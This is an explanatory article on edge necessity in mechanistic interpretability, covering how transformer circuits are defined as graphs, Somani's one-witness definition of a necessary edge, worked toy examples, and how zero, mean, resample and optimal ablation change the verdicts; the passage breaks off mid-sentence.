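# Edge necessity in neural-network circuits: definition, witnesses and limits

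## Circuits, edges and the question a necessity test asks

Edge necessity is a concept from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by analysing the computations inside it. Researchers in this field often claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, produces one particular behaviour, such as closing a string of code with the right kind of quotation mark. A circuit consists of components and the edges that carry one component's output into another. An edge of the circuit is necessary if deleting it changes the circuit's answer on at least one input from a stated set. Any such input is called a witness.

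That definition depends on earlier choices about what counts as an edge, what counts as deleting it, and what counts as the circuit's answer.

### The transformer as a graph

The examples here come from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Finally, an unembedding step converts the last vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and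 one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Components are said to "read" from the stream and "write" to it, and the stream does no processing of its own. What a head in layer 2 writes is therefore still part of the total when layer 9 reads it, unless a layer in between has cancelled it out, so layer 2 has a direct connection to layer 9 despite the six layers between them.

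Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put this in one line. If $f_i$ is the function that component $i$ computes and $y_i$ is its output, then

$$y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + \dots + y_{i-1}),$$

where $y_0$ is the embedding. Every term in the bracket is an edge. The components are the nodes, and together they make up the computational graph.

The number of edges in a model depends on how finely one divides it, so a claim that an edge is necessary has no meaning until one knows which graph it refers to. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, treats the embedding, each head and each MLP of GPT-2 small as writers, which makes 157. The readers are the 12 attention layers, the 12 MLPs and the logits. The first attention layer can read only the embedding, while the logits can read all 157 writers, for a total of 2,041 edges across the 25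 readers. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in the same model, because their graph gives each head separate inputs for its query and key (which determine where the head attends) and its value (which determines what it copies). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use a still finer division, counting every nonzero entry of a weight matrix as an edge.

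### Cutting one edge

In the 2,041-edge graph of GPT-2 small, a head in layer 7 (counting from 0) has ten downstream readers: the MLP in its own layer, the attention and the MLP in each of the four layers above, and the logits. Deleting the head changes what all ten receive, whereas deleting one of its outgoing edges changes what one reader receives from the head while the other nine still receive the head's true output.

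Because readers take in a sum, the operation amounts to swapping one term. Write $a_w$ for what writer $w$ puts out, $\tilde a_w$ for the value that replaces it, and $z_{wr}$ for a switch that is 1 if the edge from $w$ to reader $r$ stays and 0 if it goes. Reader $r$ then receives

$$x_r = \sum_w \left[ z_{wr}\, a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\, \tilde a_w \right].$$

An ordinary transformer keeps only the running total of earlier outputs, so this swap can't be made for a single reader. Bhaskar and colleagues instead store each earlier output separately and sum them again for each reader, which uses more memory.

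The extra resolution matters because a component can affect the output by more than one route. A head may raise the right answer's logit directly, through its edge to the logits, and may also influence a later head that raises it. Deleting the head mixes the two effects. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) isolated one such route in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of indirect object identification. The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They had already found a few late heads that copy a name to the output. To find what influences those heads, they replaced the outputs of earlier heads only along the routes into the copying heads' queries, and recomputed everything downstream. Four heads stood out because replacing their contribution to the queries made the copying heads attend more to John, the wrong name. Deleting the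 four heads would have shown that they mattered, but not by which route.

### Running a circuit and reading its answer

This kind of deletion is called ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes it as replacing a component's value while the model runs and comparing performance with and without the change. Ablating an edge means replacing a single input to a single component. The replacement may be zero, an average over many model inputs, or the value from a different model input, and the choice can change the test's result.

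Ablation also makes it possible to run a circuit, which is otherwise only a list of edges. To run it, one ablates every edge outside the list and gives the model a prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the resulting logits agree with the full model's.

Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not interchangeable. Wang and colleagues averaged the difference between the two names' logits. It was 3.56 in the full model and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so they credit the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. Conmy and colleagues, like Bhaskar and colleagues, compare next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses a stricter but narrower test, which requires the circuit to reach the same decision as the model on every input in a declared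 finite set. A circuit that averages 87% can still pick the wrong name on individual prompts. Requiring exact agreement on decisions rules out those errors, but the circuit's margins can still be far thinner than the model's.

"Decision" has a technical sense here. Somani fixes a small set $T$ of candidate tokens for the task and takes whichever candidate scores highest, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary:

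$$d_T(F, x) = \arg\max_{t \in T} F_t(x),$$

where $F$ is the model or circuit, $x$ the input and $F_t(x)$ the logit of token $t$. This is the projected decision. In the quote-closing task, $T$ holds two tokens, the single and the double quotation mark. The input contains a string that somebody opened with one of them, and the only question is which one comes next.

The projection records only which of the two candidate tokens scores higher, so it discards their probabilities and the margin between them. On the Mary-and-John sentences, GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49% over the whole vocabulary, but ranks it above the other name 99.3% of the time. To see the effect of ignoring margins, suppose (the numbers are invented) that a circuit gives the double quote 4.0 and the single quote 3.5. If deleting an edge lowers the double quote's score to 3.6, the answer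 stays the same and the prompt is not a witness. If the deletion lowers the score to 3.4, the answer changes and the prompt is a witness.

Quote closing is a good test case because researchers understand its mechanism unusually well, at least in a model built for the purpose. Gao and colleagues trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero and extracted a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges for the task. An early MLP has one neuron that responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. Somani's circuit for the same task, in a modified model of GPT-2's size, has three edges, which run from the embedding to the first MLP, from that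 MLP to one attention head, and from that head to the logits. Somani compares the two circuits in outline and does not claim that they are the same mechanism. The edge counts differ partly because the two circuits divide their models into parts differently.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour by keeping the circuit, ablating everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives. They test necessity by removing part of the network and checking whether the behaviour fails. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports both tests for each circuit, giving accuracy when the edges outside the circuit are replaced and accuracy when only those edges remain. The second accuracy should be close to zero if the circuit is necessary.

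Neither result implies the other. Wang and colleagues give the simplest case, a model with two identical sub-circuits running side by side. Each is sufficient to produce the answer on its own, so neither is necessary.

Most published necessity tests remove a whole circuit, or a large block of it, at once. A recent example is Senthil Kumar's work, which trains a small add-on to a model so that a behaviour concentrates in fewer edges. Senthil Kumar applied this method in eight models to four behaviours: the indirect-object task, subject–verb agreement, induction (continuing a sequence that has already appeared) and the completion of Python documentation strings. Removing the resulting circuit did far more damage than removing the same number of edges at random.

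| Behaviour | Median accuracy, intact | Circuit removed | Same number of random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (chance is 0.50) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Python docstrings | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

These figures are convincing for the circuits as wholes, but they don't test individual edges. A circuit with three working edges and a hundred idle ones could produce much the same table. Ablating smaller blocks of edges has the same limitation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks edges by a gradient-based estimate of importance and ablates them from the top down. With the top 20 removed, faithfulness falls below 0.1 in all four models tested, which the paper takes as a sign of "a compact necessary core". That may be right, but the 20 edges were removed together, and the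 result would look the same if eight of them had done nothing.

Idle edges are a real concern because a sufficiency test does not penalise them, and even the full network passes it perfectly. Search procedures favour smaller circuits, but they stop once they reach a tolerance and leave some unneeded components in place. Gao and colleagues note that their pruning retains a few nodes with negligible effect, which they removed by hand from the circuits they studied closely. Senthil Kumar tried every subset of edges in 19 circuits of at most 13 edges. Eleven had no smaller faithful subset. The other eight had surplus edges, and in the worst case the search had kept 12 edges where 3 were enough.

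Trying every subset soon becomes infeasible, since a 400-edge circuit has $2^{400}$ of them. Removing edges one at a time takes only 400 trials per input. Senthil Kumar also removed edges one at a time, and counted an edge as mattering if its removal lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points. In the concentrated circuits, the median share of edges that mattered ranged from 2.5% to 15% depending on the task, and was 100% among circuits of eight edges or fewer. In circuits of matching accuracy from the unmodified models, the median share was zero.

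Some edges in the circuits with a share of zero must still matter, because cutting all the edges would stop information about the prompt from reaching the output. Those edges either compensate for one another when one is removed or each contribute too little to reach the five-point threshold. That threshold is also stricter than the witness standard. If removing an edge lowers accuracy by five points, it must flip the choice on some prompt, so the edge has a witness. But an edge that matters on only two of a thousand prompts has two witnesses and still falls below the threshold. Senthil Kumar's shares therefore give a lower bound on the number of necessary edges in the sense used here, and the true number could be much higher.

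### From minimal circuits to necessary edges

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested circuits part by part, using a minimality criterion for nodes. For each head in the circuit, there must be some set of other heads such that removing the head after that set noticeably changes the average logit gap. Every head passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original gap. The following year, Conmy and colleagues automated a test for edges with ACDC, an algorithm that tries deleting each edge and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the output on a sample of prompts. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Both methods rely on averages and on a judgement about how large a change counts. Two definitions from 2026 are formal. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal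 Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a locally minimal circuit as a faithful one that stops being faithful when any single element is removed, and the definition works with any test of faithfulness. Somani uses no averages and requires that, for every edge the circuit retains, deleting that edge changes the projected decision on at least one input in a declared finite domain.

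## The definition of a necessary edge

Written out in full, Somani's condition on a circuit is

$$\forall e \in E,\ \exists x \in D:\quad d_T(C_E, x) \neq d_T(C_{E \setminus \{e\}}, x).$$

$E$ is the set of edges the circuit keeps, and $C_E$ is the network run with only those edges. $C_{E \setminus \{e\}}$ is the circuit with edge $e$ also removed. Somani removes $e$ by setting its contribution to zero. $D$ is the declared domain, and $d_T$ is the projected decision among the candidate tokens in $T$.

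The part from $\exists x$ onwards defines necessity for a single edge, and any $x$ in $D$ that satisfies the inequality is a witness for $e$. The phrase "for every edge" before it makes this a property of the whole circuit.

### Proving necessity and denying it

Proving that an edge is necessary takes much less evidence than denying it. One witness is a proof, and anyone can check it by running the circuit twice, with the edge and without. To deny necessity, one must show that

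$$\forall x \in D:\quad d_T(C_E, x) = d_T(C_{E \setminus \{e\}}, x),$$

which is a claim about every input in the domain. Somani's two smallest domains hold 128 token sequences each. If the first sequence tried is a witness, the search is over. If the first 127 are not, the question is still open.

The definition puts "for every edge" before "there is an input", so each edge may have its own witness, but the property is false if any edge has none. Somani's circuit, which chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket in a small model, has six edges, so at most six witnesses are needed to establish the property, and fewer if one input serves several edges. If "there is an input" came first, the definition would require a single input on which every edge matters, which is a much stronger claim.

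An edge counts as necessary if it changes the answer on at least one input, whether it does so on 1 of 128 inputs or on 64. The word "necessary" is slightly misleading here. In ordinary use, a necessary part is one that a thing can't work without, so a reader might think the circuit needs the edge on every input.

### An example with four inputs

An invented circuit, small enough to check by hand, shows the definition at work. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, and three edges into the output, which carry

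$$a = 2x_1, \qquad b = 2x_1, \qquad c = -4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the score $s = a + b + c - 0.5$, which stands for the logit of candidate A minus the logit of candidate B. The circuit's answer is A if the score is positive and B otherwise.

Edges $a$ and $b$ carry the same value and raise the score whenever $x_1$ is 1. Edge $c$ carries zero unless both inputs are 1, and then its −4 cancels the other two. The intact circuit therefore answers A on (1,0) and B on the other three inputs. Setting each edge to zero in turn gives these scores and answers:

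| Input ($x_1, x_2$) | Intact | $a$ zeroed | $b$ zeroed | $c$ zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −0.5, B | −0.5, B | −0.5, B | −0.5, B |
| (0,1) | −0.5, B | −0.5, B | −0.5, B | −0.5, B |
| (1,0) | 3.5, A | 1.5, A | 1.5, A | 3.5, A |
| (1,1) | −0.5, B | −2.5, B | −2.5, B | 3.5, A |

Edge $c$ has exactly one witness, (1,1), where the answer changes from B to A, so $c$ is necessary. Edges $a$ and $b$ have no witnesses in the table, which covers the whole domain, so they are not necessary. The circuit therefore fails Somani's condition.

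### What the verdict depends on

The verdicts in the example depend on its set-up, because a necessity claim is relative to the circuit, the domain, the candidate tokens, the deletion rule and the comparison.

The circuit comes first because the test starts from $C_E$, with everything outside it switched off. Edge $a$ has no witness in the three-edge circuit, but it would have one, at (1,0), in a circuit without $b$. Testing an edge inside the full model is a different experiment again, because many more routes are active there. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removes its top-ranked edges from the full model, so its necessity result and Somani's concern different questions. Another difference is that it removes edges in groups.

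The run must also keep only the listed edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that most studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that appears in the circuit as a source. In that paper's experiments, this looser practice inflated a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It would also invalidate a necessity test. If a component is the source of two listed edges, removing one leaves the component in the circuit as a source, so all its connections are still kept. The runs with and without the edge are then identical, and the edge can't have a witness on any input.

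The domain matters because a witness has to belong to it. Edge $c$ has no witness in a domain that leaves out (1,1).

Whether an edge is necessary depends on the candidates in $T$. With only one token in $T$, the decision could not change, so no edge would be necessary. Adding a token can make an edge necessary or unnecessary. Suppose the example had a third candidate that outscored both A and B on (1,1), with or without $c$. Removing $c$ would no longer change the decision there, so $c$ would lose its witness. If zeroing $a$ instead let the third candidate overtake A on (1,0), $a$ would gain a witness.

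The deletion rule determines what value a missing edge carries. For instance, $a$ has two witnesses if it is replaced with its average over the four inputs, but none if it is replaced with zero.

Somani compares decisions, but one could instead compare logits and count any difference. Zeroing $a$ lowers the score by 2 on both (1,0) and (1,1), so all three edges would then be necessary. Nearly every edge in a trained network would be necessary too, since few carry exactly zero on every input.

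A logit comparison therefore needs a tolerance. Hadad and colleagues use one in their definition of a robust circuit, whose outputs must stay within a distance $\delta$ of the full model's for every input in a region. If the intact example is the full model and the four inputs are the region, removing any of the three edges breaks this requirement when $\delta$ is below 2. When $\delta$ is at least 2 but below 4, only removing $c$ breaks it, and when $\delta$ is 4 or more, no single removal does. The decision test needs no tolerance, but it counts a change only if the score crosses zero.

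### When a changed decision is an error

Nothing in the definition mentions the right answer. It compares the circuit with a reduced version of itself. To say that deleting an edge makes the circuit wrong, one needs a second fact, which Somani calls projected functional equivalence. A reference program $P$ assigns the correct candidate to each input, and the circuit matches it throughout the domain:

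$$\forall x \in D:\quad d_T(C_E, x) = P(x).$$

If $x$ is a witness for edge $e$, the reduced circuit's decision on $x$ differs from $d_T(C_E, x)$, which equals $P(x)$, so the reduced circuit is wrong on $x$. Conversely, wherever the reduced circuit is wrong, its decision differs from the intact circuit's, so that input is a witness. The witnesses for $e$ are therefore exactly the inputs on which deleting $e$ causes an error, and the loss of accuracy is the number of witnesses divided by the size of the domain. If the program in the example is "A when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0", the intact circuit is always right, and deleting $c$ lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%.

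The argument also works with the full model in place of the program. If the circuit makes the same decision as the model on every input in $D$, each witness is an input on which the reduced circuit's decision differs from the model's. Somani's condition then coincides with local minimality as Hadad and colleagues define it, if faithfulness means exact agreement of decisions on $D$.

Without the matching condition, an edge can count as necessary even when deleting it improves the circuit. Suppose the intended rule had been "A whenever $x_1$ is 1". The intact circuit would then be wrong on (1,1), and deleting $c$ would correct the error. Edge $c$ would still count as necessary because it would have the same witness as before.

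This can happen with real circuits, because extraction often leaves a few errors. One of Somani's circuits for quote closing, with 17 edges, gave the wrong quotation mark on one of 512 prompts that were not used to choose it. $T$ holds only two tokens in that task, so any deletion that changed the decision on that prompt would have corrected it. A necessity result is therefore much easier to interpret when the circuit has already passed the equivalence test on the same domain.

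### Ties

The definition of $d_T$ doesn't specify what the arg max returns when two candidates have equal logits. Ties don't occur in the example because the −0.5 in the score keeps every entry in the table at least half a point away from zero. Without that constant, the intact scores would be 0, 0, 4 and 0. The circuit would then be tied on three of the four inputs, and whether each edge counts as necessary would depend on the rule for handling ties.

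| Treatment of a tie | Witnesses for $a$ | Witnesses for $b$ | Witnesses for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wins | none | none | (1,1) |
| A wins | (1,1) | (1,1) | none |
| The tie is a third answer | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| Tied inputs don't count | none | none | none |

The verdicts depend on (1,1), where zeroing $a$ or $b$ moves the score from 0 to −2 and zeroing $c$ moves it from 0 to 4. If B wins ties, only zeroing $c$ changes the answer. If A wins ties, only zeroing $a$ or $b$ does, so every original verdict is reversed.

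Two logits are rarely exactly equal in an ordinary network, but zero ablation makes exact ties more likely. If a circuit is a single chain from the prompt to the logits, cutting any link stops all information about the prompt from reaching the output. The two candidates then tie on every prompt, unless a constant term favours one of them. Numerical software commonly returns whichever tied candidate comes first in the list, so the answer would depend on the order in which the tokens of $T$ were listed.

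The tie rule matters less in a chain. The cut circuit gives the same answer on every prompt, so if the intact circuit gives both answers somewhere in the domain, the edge has witnesses under either rule. The rule affects only which prompts are witnesses. In circuits with several routes, the rule can also change whether the edge counts as necessary, as the table shows. The simplest protection is to fix the tie rule along with the candidates and to record, for each witness, the winning candidate's lead in both runs.

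### Other definitions of necessity

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) formalize the ordinary sense of "necessary", needed on every input, for the input features of a classifier rather than for edges. A feature is locally necessary for one input if it belongs to every set of features that is enough to fix the prediction there. They prove that this holds exactly when changing the feature alone can change the prediction. A feature is globally necessary if it is locally necessary for every input.

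If the global version were applied to edges, $c$ would not be necessary, because zeroing it leaves the answer unchanged on three of the four inputs. Almost nothing would count as necessary. The example's answer depends on $x_1$, but $x_1$ is not globally necessary, because changing it to 1 on (0,1) still gives B. Nor is $x_2$, because changing it to 1 on (0,0) still gives B. The problem is worse for the chain. Cutting a link makes the circuit give one fixed answer, which matches the intact circuit's answer on some prompts, so every link would count as unnecessary even though the chain is the only route from the prompt to the answer. That seems a good reason to prefer the one-witness definition for edges, even though its name can cause confusion.

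Most work on circuits uses averages instead. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from 2026, describes testing an edge's "causal necessity" by ablating it and measuring how much a task metric changes. ACDC works backwards from the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that ACDC uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a threshold $\tau$ to decide which edges to drop.

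What such a test concludes about $c$ depends on the metric and the threshold. Consider three metrics, each averaged over the four inputs with equal weight:

- The average size of the change in the score is 1 for all three edges. Zeroing $a$ or $b$ moves the score by 2 on two inputs, and zeroing $c$ moves it by 4 on one. No threshold on this metric can separate the edge with a witness from the edges without.
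- Turning the scores into probabilities for A and B gives an average divergence of about 0.12 for $a$ or $b$ and 0.39 for $c$. If one tests each edge separately, a threshold of 0.1 keeps all three, 0.2 keeps only $c$, and 0.5 keeps none.
- Accuracy falls by 25 points without $c$ and not at all without $a$ or $b$. Edge $c$ easily clears the five-point threshold that Senthil Kumar uses.

The accuracy test and the witness test give the same results here only because (1,1) makes up a quarter of the inputs. If it made up one prompt in fifty, $c$ would miss the accuracy threshold even though the circuit was the same. The accuracy test can also miss an edge when the intact circuit makes errors. If deleting the edge corrects the output on ten prompts and spoils it on ten others, accuracy doesn't change, even though the edge has twenty witnesses.

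An average, unlike the one-witness definition, reflects how often an edge matters. An edge whose only witness is one odd prompt among a million is necessary by Somani's definition, but could be ignored for many purposes. Counting the witnesses recovers most of the missing information, and Somani's GPT-2-scale verifier records all of them instead of stopping at the first.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post on choosing between rival circuits, takes a different approach and makes necessity one of four scores. The method runs the network on a clean input and a corrupted one, then exchanges values between the two runs. The circuit under test is the component, and the rest of the network is its environment. The component is sufficient if putting its clean values into the corrupted run restores the clean answer, and necessary if putting its corrupted values into the clean run removes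 that answer. The other two scores come from exchanging the environment's values instead. The component is incomplete if the environment alone can restore the clean answer, and it lacks independence if the answer needs the environment.

The post applies these scores to whole subcircuits, but they work equally well on a single edge. Let $c$ be the component and $a$ and $b$ its environment, and take (1,1) as the clean input and (1,0) as the corrupted one. Edges $a$ and $b$ carry 2 in both runs, so only $c$ differs, carrying −4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Moving the −4 into the corrupted run produces the clean answer, B, and moving the 0 into the clean run produces the corrupted answer, A. On this pair $c$ is sufficient, necessary, complete and independent. If we instead take (1,0) as clean and (0,0) as corrupted, $c$ carries 0 in both runs, so swapping its values changes neither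 answer and it fails all four tests.

In six ordered pairs of inputs, the two inputs have different answers. Edge $c$ passes every test on two of these pairs and fails every test on the other four, so its average on each score is one third. By this method, $c$ matters only for the contrast between (1,0) and (1,1), so it is neither simply necessary nor simply unnecessary. Naming that contrast arguably describes what the edge does better than a yes or a no.

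The four scores agree for edge $c$ on every pair, but not for edge $a$. With (1,0) as clean and (0,0) as corrupted again, moving $a$'s clean value, 2, into the corrupted run gives a score of 1.5 and the clean answer, A, so $a$ is sufficient and independent. Moving its corrupted value, 0, into the clean run also gives 1.5 and A, because $b$ still carries 2, so $a$ is neither necessary nor complete. In this example sufficiency always goes with independence, and necessity with completeness, because none of the three edges feeds another. In a deeper network the scores within each pair can differ, because the parts that keep their own inputs recompute from whatever the exchanged parts send them. In the post's toy network, several subcircuits had perfect sufficiency and necessity, and only completeness and independence picked out a single best set of components. The different sets of edges that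 could connect those components all scored the same.

A witness test rejects any variant that contains an edge with no witness. But two variants with different edges may each have a witness for every edge they contain, and then the test passes both.

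## How the deletion rule changes the verdict

Deleting an edge requires choosing a value to send in its place to the component that reads it. A necessity test uses this choice first for every edge outside the circuit, which determines what the intact circuit computes, and then for the edge under test. Somani uses zero in both places. The two-input example from the previous section has no edges outside the circuit, so the choice affects only the edge under test, but that is enough to reverse a verdict about whether an edge is necessary.

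### Zero ablation

Zero ablation drops the edge's term from the reader's sum. It tests whether the circuit needs the connection, including any part of its signal that is the same on every input. This suits Somani's purpose of treating the listed edges as a complete program for the task.

Zeroing an edge is a problematic deletion rule because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Suppose edge $a$ in the example carried $2x_1 + 2$ instead of $2x_1$, and the constant in the score were −2.5 instead of −0.5. The scores on all four inputs would be unchanged. But zeroing $a$ would now also remove the extra 2, and the score on (1,0) would fall from 3.5 to −0.5. Edge $a$ would gain a witness even though the circuit still computes the same function.

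*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a similar case in a small transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program, so its mechanism is known exactly. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". It uses an edge from the input to a second-layer attention head only for information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. The edge is needed under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not when its value is replaced with its value on another prompt, which preserves the information.

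Mixing deletion rules had already caused confusion. Conmy and colleagues scored three circuit-finding algorithms against the edges required under zero ablation, although the algorithms themselves used resampling or an approximation to it. All three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the edges required under resampling, and made all three work on edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

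### Mean ablation

Mean ablation replaces the edge's value with its average over a dataset. This removes the variation across the dataset but keeps any constant component, so it tests whether the circuit depends on the edge's value changing with the input.

In the example, $a$ carries 0 on two inputs and 2 on the other two, so its mean is 1. Edge $c$ carries −4 once and 0 three times, so its mean is −1. The scores and answers become:

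| Input ($x_1, x_2$) | Intact | $a$ set to its mean | $c$ set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −0.5, B | 0.5, A | −1.5, B |
| (0,1) | −0.5, B | 0.5, A | −1.5, B |
| (1,0) | 3.5, A | 2.5, A | 2.5, A |
| (1,1) | −0.5, B | −1.5, B | 2.5, A |

Under mean ablation, edge $a$ has two witnesses, (0,0) and (0,1), but it has none under zero ablation. Edge $b$ carries the same values and has the same two witnesses. Edge $c$ keeps its single witness. All three edges are therefore necessary, so the circuit passes Somani's condition, which it fails under zero ablation.

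Edge $b$ still carries $x_1$ correctly, so the flipped answers don't show that $a$ carries something the circuit can't get elsewhere. The answers flip because $a$ now adds 1 to the score on every input, a value it never carries on any of the four inputs in the intact network. The mean of a signal that takes only two values lies between them, so the network never produces it.

The mean also depends on how often each input appears in the dataset. If 80% of the prompts in the average had $x_1 = 0$, the mean of $a$ would be 0.4 and $a$ would have no witnesses. So even a definition that requires only that a witness exist depends on these frequencies. The choice of dataset also matters because averaging over general web text removes most of what the task's prompts have in common, while averaging over the task's own prompts preserves it. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same sentence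 templates but three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues found that the resulting faithfulness score kept rising as they added more prompts to that average.

### Resample ablation and witness pairs

Resample ablation gives the edge the value it carried on some other input, called the source. Write $C_E^{e \leftarrow x'}$ for the circuit in which edge $e$ carries its value from source $x'$ while everything else runs on the tested input. The edge is necessary if

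$$\exists x, x' \in D:\quad d_T(C_E, x) \neq d_T(C_E^{e \leftarrow x'}, x).$$

A witness is therefore a pair of inputs, and checking it requires both. Showing that an edge is unnecessary also takes more work, because any ordered pair of different inputs could be a witness, and a domain of 128 inputs has 16,256 such pairs.

In the example, edge $a$ has four witness pairs. The tested input is (0,0) or (0,1) and the source is (1,0) or (1,1), so $a$ carries 2 instead of 0. Edge $c$ also has four witness pairs. Three have (1,1) as the tested input and one of the other three inputs as the source, and the fourth has (1,0) as the tested input and (1,1) as the source.

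When an edge feeds straight into the score, as all three do here, the mean-ablated score is the average of the resampled scores. If the average has crossed zero, at least one resampled score must have crossed it too, so a witness under mean ablation guarantees a witness pair under resampling. This guarantee can fail if a nonlinear step comes between the edge and the output.

Resampling avoids values that the edge never carries, but it can still create combinations that no input produces, such as $a$ carrying 2 while $b$ carries 0. A source can also push the circuit towards the source's own answer. Miller and colleagues saw this in a circuit for recalling which of three sports a named athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling the whole model from prompts about athletes in a different sport gave 0%, because the replacement values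 pointed to a specific wrong sport. A witness pair may likewise show only that the edge can introduce a wrong answer, which is a weaker finding than that the circuit can't produce the right answer without it.

The opposite error arises when the source resembles the tested input too closely. Researchers often choose sources that match the tested prompt in everything but the detail of interest, a practice called counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson point out that the replacement then depends on the tested input and may reveal information about it. Suppose the source in the example always shares $x_1$ with the tested input and differs only in $x_2$. The replacement for $a$ then always equals the original, so $a$ can't have a witness. If the source differs only in $x_1$, $a$ has two witnesses. Researchers who claim that an edge is unnecessary under resampling therefore need to state which sources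 the test allowed.

### How far faithfulness scores can move

Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation experiment: the replacement value; how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; which token positions to ablate; whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that each used a different combination.

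They then varied some of these choices for the indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues, which had recovered 87% of the model's average gap between the two names. That score came from mean-ablating nodes outside the circuit, taking token positions into account. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies also lowered the score. Ablating edges at specified positions, the combination closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%, which means that the circuit typically favoured the right name by more than the full model did.

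Scores also varied widely between prompts under any single rule. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can occur when the full model's outputs for the two names are nearly equal, because calculating the score then involves dividing by a number close to zero.

A second circuit, which completes Python documentation strings in a small attention-only model, did much better under mean ablation of edges than under resampling.

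These scores measure faithfulness and don't test single edges, but they are relevant to edge necessity because the replacement rule also affects the intact circuit's output. If one rule gives that circuit a wider margin than the model's and another gives it almost none, deleting an edge must reduce the margin by much more under the first rule to change the answer. The number of witnesses could therefore differ between the rules even if the tested edge is deleted in the same way.

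### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson try to end the disagreement by first defining the question as how well the model could have performed on the task, at best, without the component. They count a component as removed only if its replacement carries no information about the input, a condition they call total ablation. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from an independently drawn source all satisfy this condition, but counterfactual ablation does not.

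They distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that later components need, or it can "spoof" them by inserting false information, so that they treat the input as a different one or receive signals that conflict. The two false witnesses that mean ablation gave edge $a$ are a case of spoofing. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson choose the constant that does the least damage:

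$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of task inputs, $M_a(x)$ is the model's output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the original. No total ablation gives a smaller expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement that is independent of the input has an expected loss equal to an average of the constants' expected losses, and the best constant's loss is at most that average.

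For the median attention head or MLP on the indirect-object task, loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resampling. By Li and Janson's argument, the replacements caused the rest of the measured damage. With 1,000 edges retained, the best circuits under optimal ablation also had 62% lower loss than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower loss than the best under resampling.

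Optimal ablation is harder to use for testing single edges. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, and the best constants change whenever the circuit does. A witness found with an approximate constant might no longer be a witness with a better one. Li and Janson also train one constant per node and use it for all of that node's ablated edges, so the constant may not be the best one for any particular edge.

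In the example, the choice of loss also determines whether $a$ has witnesses. If the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they use to score circuits, the best constant for $a$ is slightly above 0.5, just enough to flip (0,0) and (0,1), so $a$ has two witnesses. If the loss is the number of changed decisions, any constant above −1.5 and up to 0.5 is optimal, and $a$ has no witnesses.

### Testing a whole range of replacements

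Hadad and colleagues avoid picking a single value. They call a circuit patching-robust if it stays faithful for every replacement that the network can produce from a continuous region of inputs. For a tested input $x$,

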